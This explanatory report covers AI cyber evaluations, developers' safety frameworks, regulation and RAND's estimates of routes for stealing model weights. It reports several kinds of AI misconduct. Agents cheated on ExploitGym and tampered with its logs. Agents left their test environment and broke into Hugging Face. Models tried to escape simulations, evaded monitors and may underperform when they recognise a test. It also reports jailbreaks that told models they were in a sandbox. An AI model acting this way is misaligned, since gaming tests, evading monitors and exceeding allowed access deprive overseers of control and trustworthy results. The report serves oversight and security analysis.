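The agents in the Hugging Face incident were also trying to cheat. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the joint investigation, they found a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with its logs.

Cheating can inflate a score, but a grader that simply rejects the run may discard evidence of a more worrying skill. For example, an agent might fail to exploit the flaw it was given but break into another company to look for the answer. Testers have to read the record of the run to tell whether the cheating only inflated the score or also revealed such a skill, which is the main argument of *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They also need to store that record where the agent can't change it.

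Calculations based on repeated runs, including the one for Zero Energy above, assume that the runs are independent, which may not hold when agents communicate. If one agent passes a cheat to a thousand others, their thousand successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. It might hold back, leading its developer to underestimate it, or attack more freely because it thinks the target is simulated. GTG-1002's operators relied on the second effect when they told Claude that their attack was a defensive exercise. Similarly, CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard convinced Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 that it was in a testing sandbox, and the model then gave dangerous information about cyberattacks and weapons.

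Both cases concern a model's willingness to help, not its skill. A model's refusal or restraint in a test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when someone describes the situation differently. Testers can remove obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names, and check whether the behaviour changes. But they can't be certain they have found every sign, and testing on real targets instead would create the danger that containment is meant to prevent.

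### What a high or low score supports

Once someone has checked the logs for cheating, a high score shows that the model has the skill under the conditions of the test. How much this matters depends on who could reproduce those conditions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes runs with the models' cyber safeguards off, which are more relevant to what a thief with the weights could do than to what an ordinary customer could do. The thief would still need a way into the target's network and would have to avoid or outpace its security team.

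A low score supports much weaker conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the particular examples and prompts, so it is hard to prove with confidence that a system can't do something dangerous. Small samples make this harder, because a model with a 26 per cent chance of success per run would still fail ten times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. A low score is more reassuring if skilled people tried hard to get the model to perform as well as it could, with a large budget, no safeguards and several different targets.

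GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on AISI's Zero Energy test, but OpenAI named it among the models responsible for the Hugging Face break-in in its first account of the incident, according to Axios. In the break-in, Sol worked alongside a more capable model and hundreds of other agents, which AISI's test did not provide.

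## When does a test result oblige a developer to tighten security?

A high score on a cyber evaluation obliges a developer to tighten security only if a law or a threshold in the developer's frontier safety framework requires it. Developers write these frameworks and can change them, and their executives decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 shows how a cyber threshold can affect both training and release.

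### From a threshold to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would raise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before a release, staff run automated evaluations, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as assessments by outside experts.

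If the model has crossed the threshold, the group reviews a second report on the planned safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

No score automatically determines whether OpenAI must tighten security. The group weighs the quality of the tests as well as the results, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. That is sensible because token limits and tools affect scores so much. So an outsider can't work out from a model's score what OpenAI has to do next.

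A developer can tighten security only once it has proof that a model has crossed a threshold, or as soon as it can't rule that out. The second approach is more cautious, because tests are better at showing that a model has a skill than that it lacks one. Anthropic moved towards this approach in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below its thresholds, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). By February 2026 such cases had become hard to make. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it liked.

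### Customers and thieves

When a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires security controls, such as encryption and strict limits on staff access. Before outsiders can use the model, it also requires safeguards against misuse, such as trained refusals, monitoring and identity checks on customers. Large-scale use inside the company also requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully.

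Security controls are the main defense against weight theft, and they have to be in place earlier than misuse safeguards. A developer can finish its misuse safeguards just before release, but someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist. OpenAI therefore requires security controls while a model with High capability is still in development.

How much security a developer thinks it needs depends on the harm it has in mind. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that its main scenario for chemical and biological weapons involved large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around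 a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft.

This reasoning is incomplete, because a thief who posts the weights online also gives many people a model without safeguards. It would be even weaker for cyberattacks, because a single state or criminal group could do great damage with a stolen model without sharing it.

### Three policies compared

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

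| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | None | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add harm on a severe scale |
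| Weight security | None tied to cyber skill. Recommends roughly SL4 to the whole industry for novel chemical or biological weapons and for automated research | High: a list of controls, with no RAND level. Critical: no standard specified | Roughly SL2, as a recommendation |
| Attacker assumed | Varies by threshold, from opportunistic thieves to top-tier states | External and internal adversaries of unstated strength | Implied by SL2: a single capable professional |
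| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |
| If security lags | Must delay only "highly capable" models, and only in two situations that depend on competitors | High: no release until safeguards are sufficient. Critical: halt further development until standards exist | May put release or development on hold |

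Google DeepMind's policy gives outsiders the clearest measure of weight security for a cyber-capable model, but the level it names, RAND's SL2, is low. A model that could cause severe harm through cyberattacks would interest criminal groups and states, and RAND did not design SL2 to stop either of them.

OpenAI's rule for Critical models sounds much stricter, because it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the text leaves the standard to be defined later. A company could therefore satisfy the rule whether the standard it writes is demanding or lenient.

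Under Anthropic's policy, no cyber evaluation result, however high, obliges the company to tighten security. A model that was very good at cyberattacks might also cross the threshold for automated research, but Anthropic would judge that on different evidence.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, required Anthropic to put its ASL-3 safeguards in place and carry out a further assessment before deploying or storing a model that had crossed a relevant threshold. Because the rule covered storage, it addressed theft as well as misuse, since someone can steal a model that no customer has ever used.

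Version 3.0 replaced that approach on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose influence. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

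Under the new policy, Anthropic must delay development or release in two cases. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated research, meaning that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated progress in the field. Neither duty applies when several companies are close in capability and some are careless, which is when theft or misuse may be most likely.

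Readers argued over how much Anthropic had given up. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant said Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional, so making it conditional on competitors was a massive change. Anthropic's own account supports this reading, since it describes the previous policy as a commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same.

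In return, Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes, among other things, the company's security measures and how well they work. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create.

Four revisions followed by July:

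- Version 3.1, of 2 April, made it explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.
- Version 3.2, of 29 April, let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report.
- Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4, of 8 July, revised the threshold for automated research and limited who sees the full Risk Reports. Anthropic must now share them with at least 200 employees, where it previously shared them with all staff who had regular clearance.

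The last change is itself a small security measure, because fewer people can now leak the most sensitive details. None of the revisions added a cyber threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, having determined this the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the steps that followed, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Uncertainty about Astra's capabilities was therefore enough for OpenAI to tighten security, several weeks before it reached a firm conclusion.

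OpenAI slowed down partly because of the threshold and partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. After the break-in, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause affected some of Astra's training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, along with a significant number of other workloads. New monitoring used computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what the monitored models used. The delays and the computing power spent on monitoring make it hard to call the response a formality, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of it the company would have done without the Hugging Face incident.

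OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two zero-days in doing so. OpenAI also based its decision on experts' assessments of Astra against a hardened browser and operating system.

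In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The model went on sale two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on how one reads the instruction to halt. The company continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and it could argue that those controls were the Critical standard. But OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewrite was still under way on 18 August. Outsiders had to judge OpenAI's decision using a framework that did not define adequate security for a Critical model.

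The public case for release contained little about theft of the weights. The 1 September announcement describes two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm, through misuse by malicious users or through unauthorised actions of its own. The evidence covers those two dangers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In simulations with decoy targets, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

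Neither result would matter much to a thief, who could retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) but does not state what class of attacker these measures should stop. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to try, which weakens one of the layers meant to contain the model.

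Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also restrict the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. This reduces misuse by customers, but the abilities remain in the weights. Withholding more abilities from customers therefore increases what a thief gains by stealing the model instead of paying for access.

Since then, OpenAI has treated Critical models as ones it can release under conditions. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that in November the company gave a small group of vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research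 to internal use and another before public release.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of the model's cyber abilities, although the company's policy contained no cyber threshold. Anthropic was more cautious than its written policy required, but it could have released Mythos to everyone without breaking any commitment about cyber capability. The case therefore gives little assurance about what the company would do under stronger commercial pressure.

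The suspension of Claude Fable 5 later in the year followed a government order. Such an order doesn't depend on the developer's own thresholds or willingness to lose sales, but it protects the public only from uses of the model through the developer's service. The weights stay on the company's servers and still need the same protection from theft.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, but it sets no numerical level. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Under the code, they give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and state which kinds of attacker their security should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state.

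California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and explain in it how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act builds on the Californian approach.

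A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A company may also keep its legal promises separate from its voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its compliance document for both California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for that document but says the Preparedness Framework also includes practices the law doesn't require. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53 in separate documents. A regulator that wanted to enforce OpenAI's instruction to halt development, for example, would first have to show that the instruction was one of the company's legal commitments.

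Neither the EU nor California ties a particular cyber test result to a particular level of weight security. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI urged governments to require developers and the companies that host their models to secure the systems they control.

### How specific should a framework be?

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the AI safety organisation SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. For each of the 780 scores, they published quotations from the framework and their reasoning.

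Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. They had the most room to improve in governance, where such a company would have scored 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent.

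The scores assess written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it commits to. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement. Their benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, and a benchmark based on a different view of good risk management might produce different scores. Weight security is only one part of treating risk, so the totals don't measure it specifically. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped firm commitments but added regular reporting.

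The study's criticism of the discretion companies kept is more useful here than its totals. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who made the final decision. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which could lead them all to lower their standards. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

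Developers have practical reasons to keep their security and testing rules flexible. Anthropic found that lists of required controls were too rigid for future models and that new research could quickly make a prescribed test method obsolete. Its original schedule of evaluations every three months had led staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. The company once breached its policy by finishing an evaluation three days late, although the extra time had improved the results. Security experts also disagree about what would stop the strongest attackers, so a fixed list could commit a developer to the wrong defences.

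These are good arguments for leaving test methods and individual controls unspecified, but much weaker ones for leaving unspecified which attackers the defences should stop or what happens to training if the defences aren't ready. A developer could commit to withstanding a criminal syndicate by a certain date, and to suspending training if it failed, while letting its engineers choose and replace the controls.

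## Who could steal model weights, and by what routes?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 routes ("attack vectors") for stealing a developer's weights and estimates how likely each class of attacker, such as a criminal syndicate or a state, is to succeed with each one. The estimates date from 2024, when AI models were far less capable of cyberattacks than they are now. They also mostly cover covert break-ins, whereas the best-known leaks of weights began with people the developer had given a copy to.

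### How RAND made its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four others used to work at such companies. Six were government information security specialists, six came from the security industry, and two were experts on insider threats.

RAND decided which routes to include by searching for real attacks in which each one had worked. It found hundreds of cases, mostly from outside the AI industry. These are good evidence that the routes work, but they do not show how often, because RAND did not count failed attempts. It also kept a few routes without public examples, either because most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or because several experts testified that secret examples existed.

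The likelihoods come from the experts' judgement. RAND asked for initial estimates, showed the experts the combined results, collected their corrections and held workshops where they could debate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, so some scores may reflect only a few opinions. RAND calls the final numbers a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. It set aside views that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not carry out an attack that its members had already carried out several times.

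### What a score means

Each class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5, has a score between 1 and 5 for each route. The score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds. In an example from the study's announcement (RAND, 2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software and hardware that a model runs on, while the most capable state would have more than 80 per cent. If the five scores divide the scale evenly, each covers about 20 percentage points.

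These are the odds that an attack brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other barriers remain, not the odds of stealing the model. Taking over an employee's laptop counts as a success only if the laptop has useful permissions. A thief who had to complete four independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, would complete all four only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

The scores also assume a fairly weak target, an average technology company with the standard commercial protections of SL1. A developer with better defences should face lower odds of a successful attack, except on routes that consist of beating one particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware. For those routes, RAND already assumes the target has that defence.

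RAND's experts had to consider whether an attacker would be willing to carry out an attack, as well as whether it could. A low score for an armed raid could therefore reflect the cost and the risk of retaliation more than a lack of skill.

For each route, the score describes the member of the class who is best at it, so the OC3 scores are hard to apply to any real attacker. A disgruntled researcher may score highly on routes that need inside access, and a criminal gang on routes that need software flaws, but few attackers are good at both. A developer worried mainly about its own staff would have to pick out the relevant routes instead of using all the OC3 scores.

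### Nine kinds of route

RAND sorts the 38 vectors into nine categories. The table gives the number of vectors in each and one of RAND's historical cases.

| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits a software flaw to make a machine obey the attacker | Spies used four zero-days to get into the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company |
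| Compromising credentials | 4 | Logs in with someone else's password or key | An intruder broke into Uber in 2022 by deceiving people who had access |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Weakens the encryption or login system itself | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened its products |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds an unguarded copy or a badly configured entrance | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, which came to light in 2023 |
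| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits the software that runs models, or works backwards from a model's answers | Attackers exploited flaws in Ray, a tool that many leading AI companies use |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, or reaches a network cut off from the internet | The CIA picked up the sounds of an Egyptian cipher machine from an office below Egypt's embassy |
| Physical access | 7 | Reaches the machines in person, by stealth or force | Intruders posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders at a bank in London |
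| Supply chain | 3 | Compromises a supplier in order to reach its customers | Attackers hid a secret entrance in updates from the software company SolarWinds |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, threatens, deceives or plants an employee | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

One weak supplier can give attackers access to many organisations, as the SolarWinds attack showed. Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, describes the attack in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. About 18,000 organisations installed software updates that the attackers had altered. The attackers, whom investigators linked to Russian foreign intelligence, then chose more than 200 of these organisations for further intrusion, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the security company FireEye. They controlled each of these intrusions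 by hand and went undetected for about 14 months. Organisations could be compromised just by following the standard security advice to install updates promptly.

Microsoft's exposure happened without an attacker, because someone created an access token, a kind of digital pass, that opened far more data than intended. The exposed data was more than ten times the 3.6 terabytes estimated earlier for a model on the scale of GPT-4. AI developers run a similar risk with spare copies of their weights, because a security team can't protect copies it doesn't know about. These might be checkpoints left over from training or a copy that a researcher meant to delete.

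Nevo considers the software and hardware behind machine learning "shockingly insecure", even compared with other software. Companies rush products to market, the built-in software of AI chips is usually unaudited, and popular training tools depend on a large amount of outside code. Some widely used tools weren't designed for secure environments, according to warnings in their documentation. This helps explain why RAND gave the strongest states such high odds in its example.

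Recruiting an employee is also easier than outsiders tend to assume. According to RAND, a recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign state and pretend to represent a cause the employee already supports. For example, an employee who thinks AI development is moving too fast might help someone who claims to be trying to slow it down. Strong principles are therefore not a reliable protection against recruitment.

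### Why one strong defence does not make up for a gap

The categories often provide separate routes to the weights. If a thief has two independent routes, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 75 per cent. Closing one route completely lowers this to 50 per cent, and no further spending on that route can reduce it. The developer would do slightly better by halving the chance of success on each route, which would lower the overall chance to about 44 per cent.

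Some attack routes depend on others, and a single barrier, such as encrypted storage, may block several. But a better firewall doesn't protect against a bribed employee, so RAND recommends completing the measures at one security level before investing heavily in the next. It makes an exception for developers that need a high level within a few years, since they have to start on the slowest measures early.

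States also use simple routes. RAND cites a Google Cloud report that state attackers consistently exploit weak passwords, and that weak passwords accounted for nearly half of all security incidents on Google Cloud customers' accounts. A developer with elaborate protection against spies would still be vulnerable to them if it neglected its passwords.

### What only states can do

In its chapter on attack vectors, RAND counts eight that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5, although an introductory figure in the same study gives about a dozen. The lower number is the better guide because RAND bases it directly on the scores, treating a route as infeasible for a class of attacker if its score for that class is 1.

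Some of the routes RAND describes require the capabilities of a state. RAND expects that only a few capable states could break the basic encryption schemes that everyone relies on. Planting a hidden weakness in a widely used standard requires influence over the people who write standards. A military takeover of a data centre requires soldiers, although RAND allows that an exceptionally large criminal organisation might manage one. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country.

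A large stock of zero-days matters more often, because an attacker can use it quietly. RAND found that individual zero-days sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so a wealthy gang could buy one or two, while a state can collect them in bulk. Chinese rules require researchers to report flaws to the government, which, according to Nevo, passes them to its hacking organisations. A capable enough attacker could also get a steady supply by breaking into the channels researchers use to report flaws to software companies.

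An attacker with two zero-days may get past the outer defences but then fail at the next layer or set off an alarm, while one with fifty can defeat several layers and the monitoring software as well. The purchase price of a zero-day is also a poor guide to what it costs a state to use one, because a state that has paid to find a zero-day can use it against many targets for little more until somebody notices.

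On the scale suggested by RAND's example, a score of 1 could mean a chance of success as high as 20 per cent. If each of ten criminal groups had an independent 10 per cent chance of making a route work, at least one would succeed about 65 per cent of the time. A developer that expects attacks only from criminals can reasonably ignore military takeover, but should be more cautious about dismissing the other seven routes.

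RAND's estimates for states mostly concern a foreign government acting in secret. A developer has much less protection from its own government, which can search its buildings or compel its staff to cooperate. RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use such powers.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The experts gave similar estimates for ordinary digital attacks (the table's first four categories). They also agreed that insiders are a major risk and deserve considerable effort, although their estimates for specific human intelligence methods varied widely. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that it needs an insider threat programme, but less sure whether to design it to counter bribery, blackmail or planted recruits.

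Experts disagreed most about side channels and large stocks of zero-days. A side channel reveals information through the physical effects of computing, such as heat, noise or electricity use. In one experiment, researchers worked out passwords from the sound of typing, recorded by a nearby phone. Many experts thought side channels far too slow to extract a whole model. They may be more dangerous as a way to steal an encryption key, which is tiny by comparison and would let a thief decrypt a copy of the weights obtained some other way.

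The experts mostly agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were. Their views on model extraction, which means calculating a model's weights from its answers, ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers have recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. This shows that some weights can be extracted, but one layer is only a small part of a model, and a full extraction might need so many queries that the developer would notice. Distillation avoids this difficulty by copying a model's abilities without recovering its weights.

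The estimates for OC1 to OC3 were also much closer together than those for OC4 and OC5. RAND's evidence is therefore weakest on the attackers who could do the most with a stolen frontier model. More interviews might not resolve the disagreement, because much of the relevant evidence is classified. For example, few people outside government could check one expert's claim that secret US networks, which are not meant to connect to the internet, accidentally communicate with it about 300 times a year.

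### How far AI has dated the estimates

RAND scored what attackers could do in 2024 and warned that some routes might become substantially more or less feasible. Its estimates for finding and exploiting software flaws are probably the most out of date. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra used two zero-days against Chrome, a well-defended program. If Nevo is right about machine-learning software, much of it should be easier for Astra to exploit. An amateur with unrestricted use of such a model would probably have a better than 20 per cent chance of succeeding in RAND's example.

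Few amateurs have unrestricted use of the strongest models, so the current estimate for amateurs depends more on open-weight models, which are some months behind. Nobody has repeated RAND's scoring exercise to account for these models, so the size of the change is a matter of judgement.

Deceptive messages have also become easier to write. RAND observed in 2024 that tailoring a message to one person had always taken some human effort, but that language models were beginning to automate it. An amateur can now send a personalized message to every employee of a company.

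AI makes less difference to the scores for top states, which were often already high. It mainly lets a state run more operations at once, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. RAND's scores would not reflect this change, because each one describes a single operation.

The scores for physical access have probably changed least. A model can help plan a burglary, but someone still has to enter the building. Bribery and extortion also depend on people taking risks, although a model could help a recruiter identify employees with debts or grievances.

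RAND's list also omits AI agents as insider attackers, which developers now have to consider. Its five human intelligence vectors concern people. The closest entry is an attack in which an outsider's prompt tricks a model into running harmful code. That entry does not cover an agent that goes beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test environment in July 2026.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, so the average company may also be harder to attack than it was in 2024. RAND's scores could therefore be too low for a company that is slow to install updates and about right for one that uses AI to check its own systems.

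### What thieves and leakers have actually taken

RAND reported in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. The two were Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in early 2023, and someone soon posted them publicly online. In January 2024 a compressed copy of an older Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither leak required a break-in, because the developers had already sent the weights to outsiders.

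Two other well-known cases involved information about AI systems rather than weights. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of employees' discussions about its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models, and the company believed the person had no ties to a foreign government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compiled a separate list of 44 routes by which research knowledge of this kind can leave a company.

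The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were after test answers, not weights.

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of closed frontier weights by a state. They fit the experts' concern about insiders and suggest that it should extend to trusted partners, since a customer or outside researcher with a copy of the weights can leak it as easily as an employee can. They aren't enough to confirm RAND's scores, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or went unnoticed.

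The lack of a state case among the known cases is weak evidence that states have not stolen weights. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the leakers posted the weights where anyone could find them. A state that wanted to study a stolen model, or run it in its own data centres, would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

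## How do developers restrict who can reach the weights?

Developers restrict access to model weights by keeping few copies, limiting which people and programs can use them, and replacing direct file access with software that never releases the whole file. In 2024 RAND set out how to do this at each security level. Anthropic has since described many of its controls, but outsiders have checked only some of them.

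### Debugging a model at SL1

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a frontier model gives nonsensical answers about long documents. She wants to see the numbers each layer calculates as the model reads, so she can find the layer where the error starts. Many popular debugging tools get these numbers by loading the full weights.

At SL1, the lowest level, an employee logs in with a password and a code from her phone. She then copies the weights to the machine where her tools run, possibly her laptop. The developer records which account opened the weights and when, and trusts her to keep the copy on company equipment. These measures may stop an amateur who has guessed her password, but she could still copy the weights herself, and so could a professional who infects her laptop.

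### Copies and keys

A developer starts by finding every copy of the weights. At SL2, it keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and either blocks unauthorised copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and serving customers. Researchers can't make another copy on their own. Copying the full weights to a new data centre, for example, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

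Centralising works better for weights than for research know-how, which RAND describes as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Regular backups, which RAND recommends in a separate list of controls, complicate centralising because each one is another complete copy that needs the same protection as the original. RAND also recommends keeping a central inventory of models and using digital signatures to detect whether someone has altered a file.

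Encryption makes a stolen copy useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. RAND recommends 128-bit keys at SL1 and 256-bit keys at SL2, but how the developer stores the key matters more than its length. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for ordinary computers to try, but a thief can copy a key from an unprotected text file in seconds. From SL2, the developer therefore keeps its keys in a dedicated management system that requires a login. At SL3, machines that hold weights or keys don't also run less secure software, and the developer doesn't share those machines with other companies.

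Encrypting stored weights prevents someone who steals a disk or backup from reading them. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder on that computer can still take them, as can a researcher with permission to read them.

### Permissions and approval

Security engineers try to give each person and program only the access they need for their work, a principle called least privilege. At SL1, the developer assigns permissions by broad role, such as engineer or human resources. At SL2, the developer tracks the permissions of each person, device and program and removes those no longer needed, though the whole relevant development team may still have access to the weights. The developer also replaces phone codes with physical security keys, because a criminal can trick an employee into typing a code into a fake website, while a security key works only with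 the genuine one.

At SL3, a researcher needs a concrete reason for access, and her permission expires unless she renews it. Security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect. At least two people must approve any change to the code that protects the weights, so an intruder who has stolen one engineer's login cannot change that code alone. If the intruder had a 5 per cent chance of controlling any one account, the chance of controlling two would be 0.25 per cent, assuming the two were independent. The real benefit is smaller, because a busy colleague may approve a plausible request without checking it. RAND also advises developers to remove ways around the two-person rule, such as an option to force a change through.

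### Narrow interfaces

Even an authorised researcher should not be able to read the whole weights file at SL3. RAND suggests several ways for her to work with the model instead:

- **Reviewed functions.** Customers send text and receive text. Trusted researchers can also run data through the model and receive the final layer's results, or the error signals they need for further training.
- **A server with limited output.** Researchers upload any code they like and run it beside the weights, but the server restricts how much data it sends back.
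- **An isolated network.** Researchers use the weights freely on machines with no outside connection, in a place where nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

Reviewers have to consider how someone could misuse a function by calling it repeatedly. A function that returns a single weight on request may look harmless, but a program could call it a trillion times and rebuild the model.

For the limited server, RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month and a cap on the number of accounts, for example 50. It also advises developers to assume that the weights are no more than a tenth of their actual size, because a thief could compress them or use only part of the model. If a one-terabyte model is counted as 100 gigabytes, one researcher would need more than eight years to extract it within the quota, but 50 accounts together could do it in two months.

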